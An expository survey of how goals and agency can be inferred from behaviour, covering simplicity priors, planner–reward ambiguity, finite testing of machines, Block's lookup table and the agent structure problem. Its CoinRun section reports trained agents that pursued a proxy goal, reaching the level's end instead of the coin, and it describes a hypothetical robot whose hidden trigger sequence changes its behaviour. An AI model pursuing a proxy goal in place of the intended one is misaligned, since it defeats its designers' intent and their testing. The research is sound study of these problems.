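A device that plans is now penalised for the time its planning takes. Orseau and colleagues say that this greatly weakens the limit on the agent's lead, but the effect depends on how heavily time is penalised. Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions. If we ignore the rules against repetition, a program could find the best move by working through all of them. No computer could finish this, but if the penalty is the logarithm of the number of steps, the search adds only about 565 bits. Even with a planner of 1,000 bits, the search program's total is 11,565 bits, compared with 16 million for the weights. If each step added a full bit instead, the search program's total would exceed 10¹⁷⁰ bits and the weights' total would be far lower.

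Adding bits for running time only to device descriptions also creates a bias towards agent descriptions. Suppose a 200-bit program prints prime numbers so inefficiently that the first 1,023 take a trillion steps. Its device description takes 240 bits, including 40 for time. If r is 20, the goal of obeying this program takes 220 bits, and the unknown error rate adds 10. The agent description is 10 bits shorter, so a slow calculator is classified as an agent with the goal of printing primes.

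Orseau and colleagues notice that everything could look like an agent if planning adds nothing to the length of a description, and suggest reducing a goal's weight from 2^(−ℓ(u)) to, for example, 2^(−2ℓ(u)). The goal of obeying the prime program then takes 450 bits instead of 230, and the device description is clearly favoured. But the same correction can reverse the result for Go, because wanting to win now takes 20,000 bits, while the search program still takes 11,565. In a more compact language that states the rules and the aim in 1,000 bits, wanting to win would take 2,000 bits and the search program 2,565, so the agent description would be favoured again. In general, when the bits for a goal are doubled, the agent description is favoured only if the goal is shorter than the planner and the penalty for its running time combined.

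Orseau and colleagues also suggest a prior that reflects the observer's own knowledge and computing power. This would suit the Go network well. An observer who plays Go can often recognise a strong move but can't search 10¹⁷⁰ positions or calculate with a million weights, so the goal is the simpler description for that person. It may not be for someone with the weights and a fast computer.

### Separating a planner from a reward

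So far a single error rate has covered all of an agent's mistakes, but people make systematic mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask whether simplicity could reveal a person's reward if the observer doesn't know how the person plans. They define a planner p as any function from a reward R to a policy. A pair (p, R) fits a policy π if p(R) = π. They assume the observer knows the environment and the person's complete, deterministic policy.

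Even the robot that presses switch in A and stay in B has very different pairs that fit:

| Planner | Reward | Description of the robot |
|---|---|---|
| makes these two presses whatever the reward | 0 for everything | follows a habit |
| takes the highest immediate reward | 1 for these presses, 0 for others | likes the presses it makes |
| takes the lowest immediate reward | −1 for these presses, 0 for others | always does what it dislikes most |
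| looks ahead and gets the highest total | 1 for each step in B | likes B and plans well |
| looks ahead and gets the lowest total | −1 for each step in B | dislikes B and plans as badly as possible |

If the planner is unknown, any reward can fit, because some planner turns it into the observed policy. Watching the robot in other rooms can solve this problem when the planner is known, but not when it is unknown, because a robot that likes B and plans well will always behave like one that dislikes B and plans as badly as possible.

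Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by K, the length of the shortest program that produces something. From any pair that fits, a short instruction to apply the planner to the reward produces the policy, so K(π) is at most K(p, R) + a for some small a. A few more lines turn the policy into the habit pair (the policy as a fixed habit, with zero reward), at a cost of b bits. Therefore

K(habit pair) ≤ K(π) + b ≤ K(p, R) + a + b.

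No pair that fits can be more than a + b bits simpler than the habit pair. The same argument works for pairs in which the reward marks the policy's own actions. The argument requires a language that can express these operations briefly. Only someone who already knew the correct pair could design a language that gives it the code 0.

The habit pair is what Orseau and colleagues would call a device. Armstrong and Mindermann have therefore extended the argument about a constant difference in complexity to a person who everyone agrees has goals. Someone using a simplicity prior may still conclude that the person is following a habit.

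Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward also adds very little length. "Get the highest total" and "get the lowest total" are about equally long instructions, and a penalty may be as easy to state in a given language as a reward. A difference of only ten bits would make one pair 1,024 times as probable as the other, but the fact that one pair was slightly shorter would be poor evidence about what the person likes.

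The mistake could make a helper that acts on the inferred reward perform badly. Using a result from Tom Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann show that whatever policy the helper chooses, it loses at least half of the most that any policy could lose under some reward. Opposite rewards show why, since anything that raises the helper's score under one lowers its score under the other.

### Whether the intended pair is simple

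These results show that the habit pair is nearly as simple as any other, but the pair that people would recognise as correct might be just as simple. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it is probably much more complex. They call this a conjecture because nobody has formally defined the correct pair.

Their main reason is that the correct pair has to describe a person's biases in detail. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for goods. A correct planner would have to specify how strong this effect is for each person, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The habit pair contains no information about bias, because no action is worse than any other when the reward is always zero.

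Armstrong and Mindermann add that people disagree about what counts as a mistake. American and Indian participants in one study explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choosing between gambles, people differ over which choices are rational, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. If the correct pair depends on such judgements, it must contain information that isn't in the policy. Nobody has found a simple method of deriving the pair despite a very long search, and Armstrong and Mindermann take this as further evidence that the pair is complex.

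But a pair can contain more information than a policy without needing a longer program. If a person's brain works by combining something like wants with something like a planner, the shortest program for their behaviour may do the same. Stating the correct pair would then take hardly more bits than stating the policy. The habit pair would be short only because the program for its "habit" already contained the wants and the planner.

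A comparison with physics supports this objection. Physicists explain events with laws and initial conditions, but one could instead propose a single law stating that exactly those events happen. The shortest way to describe those events may be to compute them from the real laws, so the artificial law can be almost as short as the real ones. Few people would conclude from this that simplicity cannot help identify the laws of physics.

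The objection weakens the claim that the correct pair is much more complex. But Occam's razor still can't pick out the correct pair, because it would be about as simple as the habit pair and its own opposite. This tie matters more than it does in physics, where someone who only wants to predict what will actually happen can use either set of laws. Finding a person's goal requires knowing how the program divides into planner and reward, and a brain may not divide neatly into two such parts.

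Counting running time does not break the tie either. Armstrong and Mindermann consider adding the running time, or its logarithm, to the length of a pair. The habit pair takes no longer to run than the policy. A planner that checks which action the reward marks would have to run the policy once for each possible action. If it receives the reward as a program, however, it can recognise the program's form and run the policy only once. Unlike Orseau and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann also count the planner's time, so the change gives no advantage to pairs that plan.

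Some people have suggested requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex. This would exclude the habit pair, but not a pair that treats behaviour in half of the situations as habit and rewards obedience in the other half. Each new requirement may still allow other artificial pairs.

### Assumptions that simplicity does not supply

People often agree about what others want and when they are making mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that come from neither simplicity nor observation, and call these normative assumptions. One example, that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want, would exclude the planner that always does its worst.

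Researchers have tried more detailed assumptions. Owain Evans and colleagues infer a person's preferences together with particular biases, such as planning only a short way ahead. Armstrong and Mindermann describe another method, which starts with a planner that makes only random mistakes and adjusts it to fit the person's systematic ones. They consider this method promising, but warn that a wrong model of a person's reward can lead to disastrous decisions made with high confidence.

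Information other than behaviour may also help. In their example, Alice is playing poker and holds a full house. Bob can beat her only with four tens, which is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want his money and believe, given the odds, that she has the better hand. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and believe, given his confidence, that he has the better hand. Calling fits both explanations, although the rewards are opposites in this hand. If we could read her algorithm and found that it estimates her chances of winning from the cards and calls when they are above half, we would conclude that she wants the money. This assumes we have correctly identified which part of the algorithm represents her chances.

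These difficulties matter less to an observer who only wants predictions. All the pairs that fit a policy predict the same behaviour, so such an observer can use whichever is most convenient. In a forum post, *preferences as an instinctive stance*, Armstrong contrasts Dennett's intentional stance, which aims at better predictions, with a stance that aims to learn people's preferences in order to satisfy them.

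### Weighing a goal against how well a system achieves it

The goal of increasing entropy, or disorder, is short to state and almost everything achieves it, so achieving it is poor evidence of wanting it. Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, gives a formula that takes this into account. He considers cellular automata, grids of cells like the Game of Life, and asks what a pattern of cells s wants. The probability that it has the utility function u is

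P(u | s) = P(s | u) · P(u) / P(s).

P(u) is higher for goals with shorter descriptions. P(s | u) is the probability that a roughly rational chooser trying to maximise u would choose the pattern s. This probability is low if many other patterns would serve u just as well, because the chooser might have picked any of them.

Suppose that there are 1,024 possible patterns and the chooser picks at random among those that serve the goal best. Entropy and sugar take equally long to describe as goals, while identifying one exact pattern takes 10 more bits:

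| Goal | Patterns that serve it best | P(s given u) | Factor for extra length | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increase entropy | 1,024 | 1/1,024 | 1 | 1/1,024 |
| Reach sugar | 4 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/4 |
| Have exactly this pattern | 1 | 1 | 1/1,024 | 1/1,024 |

The goal of reaching sugar is 256 times as probable as either the trivial goal or the contrived one. The formula penalises trivial goals for being easy to achieve and contrived goals for having long descriptions. Oesterheld has no separate category for devices. He expects that for a pattern with no particular purpose, only a constant utility function, which values all outcomes equally, will get a high probability.

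Oesterheld treats a pattern's own goal as equivalent to the goal of someone who might have chosen it. A rock that exactly fits a pipe could therefore score well for wanting to block it. He accepts that no true intention exists beyond the physical pattern. He wants to define the welfare of everything in a physical world for ethical purposes, by weighting each possible utility function by its probability. He acknowledges that no computer can calculate the result, and that defining a rational chooser would require settling disputes in decision theory.

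Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed a similar formula that replaces the rational chooser with a comparison to random policies. The weight of a utility function U is proportional to

2^(−K(U)) / Pr(a random policy achieves U at least as well as the system does).

If the patterns in the table are equally likely policies, this again makes sugar 256 times as probable as the alternatives. As with Oesterheld's formula, the weights depend on the language the observer uses to state the goals, and changing that language could easily outweigh this 8-bit lead.

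In an earlier proposal, Kosoy asks how much more complex a policy has to be than the goal it serves. A policy π has a goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there are a utility function U and beliefs ζ such that every policy π′ that does at least as well as π satisfies

C(π′) ≥ C(U) + D(ζ₀ ‖ ζ) + g.

C measures complexity, and D measures how far the beliefs depart from a standard starting point ζ₀. If the goal is to obey the policy's own rule, C(U) is about as large as C(π), so g is close to zero. A high g requires a goal that is simple to state but hard to achieve. This requirement excludes contrived goals, so no list of permitted goals is needed. Changing the reference language alters g by only a constant, which matters little when g is large.

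If C counted only length, however, g would usually be at most about the length of the planner for a policy made up of a planner and a goal. Kosoy therefore also counts the memory and the logarithm of the time needed to prepare and run a policy, each weighted as the observer chooses. Because of the logarithm, a brute-force search over n bits adds about as much to C as storing n bits. She later found that length alone can also work if the beliefs cover so many possible environments that no program can plan perfectly for them. In that version, only an uncomputable policy could have an infinite score.

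A high score would show that some simple goal accounts for a complicated policy, but several goals might do so. Kosoy conjectured that when g is high enough, the best policy for any one of these goals is nearly the best for the others. She has since said that her formal statement of this conjecture is probably false, although another version might be true.

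## How much behaviour must be observed

To judge whether a policy serves some simple goal, an observer must know the policy. McGregor and colleagues assume that their theorist knows, or at least has a model of, how the system would respond to any number of different input sequences over any number of trials. A real observer has only a finite record, which omits most of the possible input sequences. Several policies fit such a record, and several goals can fit even a fully known policy.

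### No finite experiment is enough by itself

In *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956), the mathematician Edward Moore considered an experimenter who chooses the inputs to a deterministic machine in a sealed box and watches its outputs. He proved that after any finite experiment, even one on several identical copies of the machine, some machine that behaves differently from the one in the box would have given exactly the same results.

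A finite set of tests cannot rule out a later change in behaviour. Suppose the longest test has T inputs. A machine with an added counter that changes every output after T inputs would pass all the tests, then go wrong at the next step. A thermostat that has worked perfectly for ten years could still contain such a counter.

The counter needs extra states, so the experimenter can exclude it by assuming a limit on the number of states. If two deterministic machines with at most n states each ever respond differently, they do so on some sequence of at most 2n − 1 inputs. An experimenter who knows that a thermostat has at most two states therefore needs to try only the 27 possible sequences of three readings, starting each time with the thermostat in its original state. The results determine its response to sequences of any length. For a machine with seven states and ten possible inputs, the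 same method requires 10¹³ sequences.

### A lock with seven states

That figure is only an upper limit, but some small machines are still hard to identify. One example is a lock that receives one digit at a time and outputs "closed" until the last six digits are 4-0-9-2-7-1, after which it always outputs "open". It has seven causal states, one for each count of correct digits so far (0 to 5) and one for being open. A wrong digit sends the count back to 0, or to 1 if the digit is a 4.

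A box that always reports "closed" has one causal state, and it matches the lock on every sequence that does not contain the combination. An experimenter who doesn't know the combination can only keep trying, because each report of "closed" rules out only the last six digits entered. The tries can overlap, since each new digit completes a new run of six. A string of N digits contains N − 5 such runs, so covering all million combinations takes at least 1,000,005 digits, and some strings of that length do cover them all. In the worst case, the right combination comes last, and the search takes about eleven and a half days at one digit per second. A lock with a twelve-digit combination has only 13 states, but the same search would take more than 30,000 years.

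The seven-state lock needs to store at most 2.81 bits, so a minimal model can be tiny and still be very hard to discover.

### Learning with a teacher

The lock is easy to learn with some outside help. The computer scientist Dana Angluin distinguishes several kinds of question that a learner might ask about an unknown set, including membership and equivalence queries. In a membership query, the learner asks whether a particular item belongs to the set. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a complete description of the set, and the teacher either accepts it or supplies an item on which it is wrong. Worrell (2017), in *Exactly Learning Regular Languages with Membership and Equivalence Queries*, explains how Angluin's algorithm L* uses both kinds of query to learn a finite machine. For the lock, the set consists of the digit sequences that leave it open.

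The learner fills in a table. Each row is a sequence of inputs so far, each column is a possible continuation, and each entry records the output after the sequence and then the continuation. Two rows with different entries must belong to different states. Causal states sort histories in the same way, but they compare every possible future, while the table contains only a few continuations. The learner proposes a machine once adding any one input to a row that represents a state always gives a row that matches one already found. If the proposal is wrong, the teacher gives a counterexample that leads to at least one new state, so the learner makes at most n − 1 wrong proposals for a machine with n states.

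With the lock, the learner first proposes a box that is always closed. Suppose the teacher replies with the counterexample 4-0-9-2-7-1, which replaces about a million attempts. In one version of the algorithm, the learner then builds a table with the beginnings of this sequence as rows and its endings as columns. After the learner adds every one-digit extension of the beginnings as a row, the table has 71 rows and 7 columns, and its 497 entries are enough to identify all seven states.

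Fisman notes in *Inferring Regular Languages and ω-Languages* that neither kind of query alone is enough for efficient learning. In practice, people often have no teacher who can answer equivalence queries, so they run many tests instead. Suppose a learner tries the always-closed model on 3,000 random six-digit sequences, each on a fresh lock, and finds no mistake. The learner can be 95% confident that the model is wrong for fewer than one such sequence in a thousand. The model is in fact wrong for only one in a million, but that one is the combination, so the model will fail when someone who knows the combination uses the lock.

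### Records that leave inputs out

An observer who can't choose the inputs is worse off. In the room that is always cold, the smallest machine that fits a thermostat's record is a switch stuck on, and watching longer there won't correct this. Even when every input can occur, rare sequences may take a long time to appear. If the lock receives random digits, it has about a 90% chance of still being closed after 100,000 of them.

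Gaps in the record also make it harder to find the smallest deterministic machine that fits. An efficient method exists if the record covers every input sequence up to a certain length. If some of those sequences are missing, the problem is in general NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an efficient method and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Even if someone finds the smallest machine, it may be the wrong one, as it is in the cold room.

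Systems that behave randomly need repeated trials as well. A thermostat with a 1% chance of wrongly turning the heater on at each hot reading has a 5% chance of making no mistakes in 300 hot readings. If the fault occurs only after a particular history, the observer needs about 300 trials of that history to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

### The coin at the end of the level

Two systems may behave identically in every observed situation and still pursue different goals in others. Suppose the corridor robot also receives a digit at each step, and that after the sequence 4-0-9-2-7-1 it turns round and heads left permanently. Until that sequence appears, its record is the same as that of a robot that always steps right. Any method that uses only the record must give the two robots the same probability of being an agent and the same probable goals.

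This robot is contrived, but the design of a well-known experiment produced a similar ambiguity by accident. The experiment used CoinRun, a simple video game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to test how well trained agents cope with new levels. The character starts at the far left, and a single coin lies at the far right. A level ends if the character hits an obstacle or after 1,000 time steps. The coin is the only source of reward. An agent whose goal is to get the coin should therefore play the same way as an agent whose goal is to reach the right-hand end.

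In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained agents on game levels where a coin worth 10 points was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random, reachable place. The agents got through these levels competently, but they often missed the coin and carried on to the end. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agents' skills carry over to the new levels but the intended goal does not. They also trained agents with the coin in a random place on some of the training levels. The larger the share of such levels, the less often the agents ignored the coin in the tests.

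*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with the same result. When the coin was in the middle of the level, the agent typically ignored it and ran to the end. Surprisingly, spreading the training coins evenly over just the rightmost 20% of the level was enough to make an agent collect coins anywhere in it.

*CoinRun* (2023) trained agents on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million time steps. In testing, the standard agent outperformed the benchmark by 3.63%, but this may not reflect any interest in the coin. The researchers consider it plausible that the agent had only learned to avoid monsters and lava and not to get stuck. They then tried their own method, which kept learning in the test levels, and report that this agent generalised to the intended goal. If so, seeing the new levels helped even though the agent received no reward information in them.

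None of this would mislead an observer who knew the trained agent's complete input-output behaviour, since that includes its responses to levels with the coin in the middle. But no one can try every input. The agent sees colour pictures of 64 by 64 pixels, and more than 10²⁹⁰⁰⁰ such pictures are possible. Most would never occur in any level, so the observer has to choose tests by guessing which goals are worth distinguishing.

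Moving the coin shows whether an agent is heading for the coin or the end of the level, but not whether an agent that heads for the end wants to reach it, wants to touch the wall there, or has a habit of running right. Whether a result counts as a failure also depends on what the designers intended. In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, an agent's preference for gems over lines is misgeneralisation only if the designers meant it to collect lines.

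### Bounds on behaviour in a new environment

An observer who can't run the right test may still be able to narrow down what a system will do, given strong enough assumptions about it. Bellot and colleagues work out how much an observer can predict in this way. They assume that the system behaves as if it had a causal model of its surroundings and chose whatever has the highest expected utility under that model. They also assume grounding, meaning that the model gives the correct probabilities for the effects of every action in the environment already observed. The observer knows these probabilities and can see the utility.

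Their medical example, with two treatments and a drug that holds blood pressure at one level, shows how the bounds arise. In the data, 40% of patients already have that blood pressure without the drug. Among these patients, the first treatment works for half and the second for all. The drug makes no difference to them, so the system must expect the same results with it. For the other 60%, it may expect any results. It may therefore believe that, with the drug, the first treatment works for anywhere from 20% to 80% of all patients and the second for anywhere from 40% to 100%, which gives the range of −40 to +80 percentage points for the second treatment's advantage.

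More generally, let p be the share of patients who already have that blood pressure, and let a₁ and a₂ be the two treatments' success rates among them. The smallest advantage that the system could attribute to the second treatment is

p(a₂ − a₁) − (1 − p).

If this bound is positive, the system will not choose the first treatment. With success rates of a half and 1, it is positive when p is more than 2/3. If p is a half or less, no difference in success rates can make it positive. Bellot and colleagues prove that such bounds are exact, so whenever the bound does not exclude a choice, some model that fits all the data makes that choice at least as good as the alternative. Data from other environments where experimenters have already fixed some of the relevant variables can narrow the range.

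The observer also has to know what will change. If the system learns only that something about blood pressure will be different, but not how, Bellot and colleagues prove that no behaviour in the old environment can rule out any choice in the new one. Knowing how common each blood pressure is among the new patients helps somewhat. In their example, the share with high blood pressure rises from 40% to 90%. The observer can then conclude that the second treatment's advantage for those patients is at least −55 points, but still has no useful upper limit.

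Relaxing the assumptions weakens the bounds. If the system's probabilities may be off by up to 0.1, the lower limit on the second treatment's advantage in the original example falls from −40 to −55 points. If the system ignores small differences in utility, the observer can exclude a choice only if it is worse by more than the largest difference the system ignores.

The assumption that matters most for goals is that the observer can see the utility. Bellot and colleagues also consider a system that pursues a proxy, something that usually accompanies the measured outcome. Suppose that whenever a patient does well by the official measure, there is at least a 90% chance that the patient also does well by the system's own measure. The lower limit on the second treatment's advantage is then −64 points. The formula for this limit is

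0.9 · Pr(the patient has that blood pressure and does well on the second treatment) − 1,

which can never be above zero, whatever the data. Knowing only that the proxy usually accompanies success is therefore not enough, by this formula, to exclude any choice. CoinRun shows why this is reasonable. In training, every agent that got the coin had also reached the end of the level, so the correlation was perfect, and it was still no guide to what the agent would do when the coin moved. Bellot and colleagues expect more informative bounds where the observer knows more about how the proxy and the official measure are related.

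Behaviour can't reveal some beliefs even when the assumptions hold. For example, if 60% of the patients in one group do well on a treatment, the system could believe that anywhere from 0% to 100% of them would have done well had they belonged to another group. Behaviour therefore can't show that the system regards its own decisions as unfair in this sense, or as nearly fair. Behaviour puts tighter limits on beliefs about harm. If one treatment works for 40% of patients and another works for 60%, the system must believe that between 0% and 40% would recover on the first but not on the second.

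### What a finite record can establish

A record can refute claims about a deterministic system without assumptions about untried inputs. One wrong output refutes a proposed rule. If the digit 1 leaves a lock closed once and opens it another time, the lock has at least two causal states. No finite record can set an upper limit on the number of states, because the system might contain a counter that changes its behaviour only after more inputs than were recorded. A proposed goal is harder to refute than a proposed rule, because an agent that runs past the coin may want it but fail to recognise it.

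The results about ambiguity also hold when only part of the behaviour is observed. Two rewards that fit a complete policy fit every part of it, so a shorter record can't make it easier to choose between them. McGregor and colleagues proved that every deterministic policy has some goal that fits it, and this applies to each deterministic policy consistent with the record.

To draw conclusions about the whole policy, however, the observer has to assume something about untried inputs. This applies to claims that a given ε-transducer is the right one, that a system will pursue the same goal everywhere, or that it only ever follows a simple rule. If future inputs come from the same source as past ones, good performance so far is evidence of good performance on average, though not in rare cases. If the system is rational and well informed, and the observer knows what will change, Bellot and colleagues'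 bounds apply.

A limit on the number of states would be the most powerful assumption, but an observer can't infer it from behaviour. The observer might get it from the hardware. For example, a thermostat with one bit of memory has at most two states. But a neural network that carries 300 16-bit numbers from one step to the next could have as many as 2⁴⁸⁰⁰ states, which is too high a limit for Moore's method to be useful. Finding that limit also requires examining the network's internals.

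## Whether the inner mechanism matters

Opening a system to count its possible states may also reveal how it chooses its outputs. The maze robot that plans and the one that looks up its turns in a list always steer alike, so a minimal model leaves out the difference between them. Whether that difference matters to what the robots want depends partly on what "want" means, and philosophers have argued over a similar question about "intelligent". It is also a question about evidence, since some behaviour is much harder than other behaviour to produce without planning.

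### A machine with every answer ready

The best-known argument that mechanism matters comes from Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Block imagines programmers who list every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one side's replies are all sensible. A simple machine stores the list. Each time someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that match everything typed so far, picks one at random and types its next sentence. To give the replies a consistent personality, the programmers could write down what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

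The machine would reply sensibly to whatever anyone typed, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun beforehand. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it. He also says it would be chauvinism to call Martians unintelligent if they behaved like us but their minds worked on different principles. He claims only that at least one kind of processing, looking up stored replies, is too simple to count as intelligent.

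Block adds that the machine would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced it, so he judges intelligence by the processing that happens now. Under Kenton and colleagues' causal test, however, a lookup table's origin can affect whether it counts as an agent.

Someone who extends Block's argument to goals could say that the planning robot wants the reward, while the robot with the list only repeats a planner's choices. Someone who follows Dennett could say that both want it, because the same goal predicts both equally well. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its processing, shows that it lacks intelligence. If so, the machine's behaviour must differ somewhere from that of an intelligent speaker, and the difference would appear in its ε-transducer. That argument can't distinguish the two robots, because they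 are designed to steer alike.

### How big the table would have to be

One objection is that nobody could build Block's machine. The psychologist George Miller and his colleagues estimated that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words. Block supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense and that an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences. The machine's list would then contain 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. If the two sides take turns and the machine stores only one reply to each remark, the number falls to about 10⁷⁵⁰, which is still far too many to store.

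Block answers that the machine only has to be logically possible, because his opponents are making a claim about the concept of intelligence. He also thinks a much smaller machine might do as well as most people, who misread sentences, get bored and lose focus. A smaller machine could be enough if the test used only the 850 words of Basic English, for example, or if the machine combined a modest table with conversational tricks.

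Dennett, responding to an early version of Block's paper, proposed that intelligence means replying sensibly without a search that grows exponentially. Block points out that this is a condition on the inner processing, which concedes his main point. He also doubts that it is the right condition. If it forbids methods that need exponentially growing computation, human brains may not meet it, and if it only requires that the computation stay feasible for the length of the test, some version of his machine may meet it. A computer that calculated the path of every particle in a person's body could also reproduce that person's replies without an exponential search, and Block doubts that it would be intelligent.

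These answers work well against a definition of intelligence but are much weaker against using behaviour as evidence of mechanism. An observer who meets a system of ordinary size that talks sensibly for an hour on any subject can be almost certain that it isn't looking up whole conversations. But this conclusion depends on the system's size as well as its behaviour, and the ε-transducer doesn't include information about size.

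The conclusion also rules out less than it seems to. Suppose a robot in the maze looked up the complete sequence of its readings since it started. With three possible readings at each step (left cue, right cue or no cue), a table for 20 steps needs

3 + 3² + … + 3²⁰ ≈ 5.2 billion rows,

which would fit on a memory card. A table for 200 steps needs more than 10⁹⁵ rows, which exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe. A robot that steers correctly for 200 steps, whatever its readings, therefore can't be using such a table. It could still be a latch with one bit, because all those histories fall into just two causal states.

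If a system is competent and bounded in size, it must compress its histories somehow. This is evidence of planning only if no short rule can perform the task without planning. In the maze, a short rule can. For harder tasks, the observer has to judge whether such a rule exists and may get this wrong, since AlphaGo's policy network plays Go at a high level without searching ahead.

### From agent-like behaviour to agent-like structure

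Researchers in agent foundations, a field that looks for mathematical theories of agency, want to replace this judgement with a theorem. In 2019 Scott Garrabrant asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. John Wentworth later described a possible answer as an example of a "selection theorem", which would show that systems selected for their behaviour have a certain structure. *Agent structure problem*, a wiki page on the history of the question, calls the idea a "pre-formal conjecture".

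Wentworth's *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022), a forum post, considers systems that steer distant parts of the world into a small set of their possible states. Wentworth conjectures that such a system very probably contains a model of the world and a process that searches for actions. In the comments, Alex Flint suggested possible counterexamples. A pathogen can leave a whole population coughing, and a program that exploits a security flaw can take over computers across the internet, but neither has a world model or makes plans. Adam Jermyn replied that neither steers the world robustly, because immune systems adapt and people fix software. Wentworth said he had meant robustness to be part of the problem from the start.

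Flint's example of natural selection is harder to classify. Populations adapt to many obstacles as they spread, but it isn't clear what part of natural selection would count as a model or a plan. One could save the conjecture by counting whatever produced a system as part of that system. A lookup table would then be evidence of the planner needed to fill it in, but we could no longer use the conjecture to infer what is inside the table.

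Flint also argues that even a system that models the world and plans may not have separate parts for modelling and planning. He describes a program that starts with some plan and repeatedly samples possible world models. It scores each model by the standard an ordinary agent would use to choose its model, then adjusts the plan slightly to do better in the sampled models, giving more weight to those that score well. The program's memory never holds an overall picture of the world. Flint claims that in the long run it still reaches the same plan as an agent that first settles what the world is like, though it generally needs more computation.

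This is a sketch, not a proof, and one could object that scoring world models is still a kind of modelling. If the sketch is right, though, good behaviour alone doesn't guarantee that a system has a separate world model that an observer could find in its memory. Flint says it would be very interesting to show that the most efficient version of such a program has to keep modelling and planning separate.

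In *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024), Altair sets out what a theorem would have to contain. Altair provisionally takes agent structure to consist of a world model that updates on observations, a planning module that finds candidate actions and predicts their outcomes, and a representation of values that selects an outcome. Altair imagines running every policy from some class in every environment from another, measuring its performance, and discarding the policies that do badly. The question is how much agent structure the remaining policies must have.

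The environments have to be varied. If they were all mazes without loops, a policy of always following the left-hand wall would find the way out without any agent structure. Lookup tables are also a problem because a table can copy any successful policy. Altair suggests excluding them by limiting the length of a policy's description, since a table needs a row for every sequence of observations. The limit must still be high enough to allow at least one real agent. Another option is to require good performance in new environments, for which a finite table may have no rows.

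The hoped-for result would have the form

S(π) ≥ f(d, T, r),

where S(π) is the amount of agent structure in policy π, d is the longest description allowed, T is how long the policy has run, and r is how far its performance falls short of the ideal. The bound should rise as d falls towards the length of a real agent, T grows and r shrinks. Anyone who knew a neural network's number of parameters, running time and performance could then calculate the least agent structure it must contain.

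Altair says that the proposed theorem isn't yet a conjecture, because most of its terms are undefined, and that a disproof would be just as exciting as a proof. An observer could calculate a policy's performance from its ε-transducer and a description of the environments, but not the length of the program that the system runs. The theorem also wouldn't identify the goal. It measures performance by a standard fixed in advance, and Altair notes that a policy that does well by one utility function may be optimizing a similar one, as with reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level in CoinRun.

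### Recovering a world model from choices

*General agents contain world models* proves a narrower claim, using a method that recovers a world model from an agent's policy and known goals. The proof assumes that the environment has finitely many states, at least two actions, and fixed transition probabilities, and that every state can be reached from every other. It also assumes that the agent sees the state, receives a goal as an instruction, and chooses its actions deterministically.

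The goals consist of simple conditions, such as being in a given state now, at the next step or eventually. The agent may have to meet several conditions in order, and the number of conditions is the goal's depth. A goal can also offer alternatives. A maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. For every goal up to some maximum depth, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. With δ = 0.5, it must be at least half. The theorem doesn't require the agent's preferences to be rational in any further sense.

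The robot with two buttons shows how the method works. Suppose that pressing switch in room A now moves the robot to B only with some probability p, which the observer doesn't know. The observer tells the robot to achieve one of two things. It can press switch first, and then make ten tries from A of which at most k succeed. Or it can press stay first, and then make ten tries of which more than k succeed. The opening press doesn't count as a try and only shows which option the robot is pursuing. The robot can't influence how often the button works, so it should choose the more probable option. If p is 0.7, the chances are:

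| k | At most k successes | More than k successes | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | more than k |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | more than k |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | at most k |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | at most k |

The observer raises k from 0 and notes the value at which the robot first chooses "at most k". The best possible robot switches at 7, the median number of successes, and the observer divides this by the ten tries to estimate p as 0.7. A robot with δ = 0.5 might switch at 6, 7 or 8, because at k = 6 and k = 7 the worse option is still more than half as likely as the better one. The observer would then estimate p as 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8.

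For N tries, the proof gives the bound

|estimate − p| ≤ √( p(1 − p) / (N(1 − δ)) ).

A goal with N tries has a depth of 2N + 1. With ten tries and δ = 0.5, the bound for p = 0.7 is about 0.2. A robot with δ = 0.9, which only has to achieve a tenth of the best possible success rate, gives the same bound with 50 tries. So even an agent that often fails must reflect the true probabilities closely if it maintains its success rate on long enough goals.

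Short goals reveal less about rare events. With ten tries, the best choices are the same for every p above about 0.93, so a robot could treat a button that fails once in 20 presses as perfectly reliable. Goals that end at the next step reveal nothing about the size of any probability. The proof uses ties, which the zero reward also creates in inverse reinforcement learning. If all the actions have the same effects, every choice is optimal whatever those effects are. Longer goals avoid this problem because the more probable number of successes depends on p even if both buttons do the same thing.

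The researchers tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random experience, with ten agents for each amount. With the longest goals, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.155 for the agents with the least experience to 0.031 for those with the most. These low errors are encouraging because all the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them.

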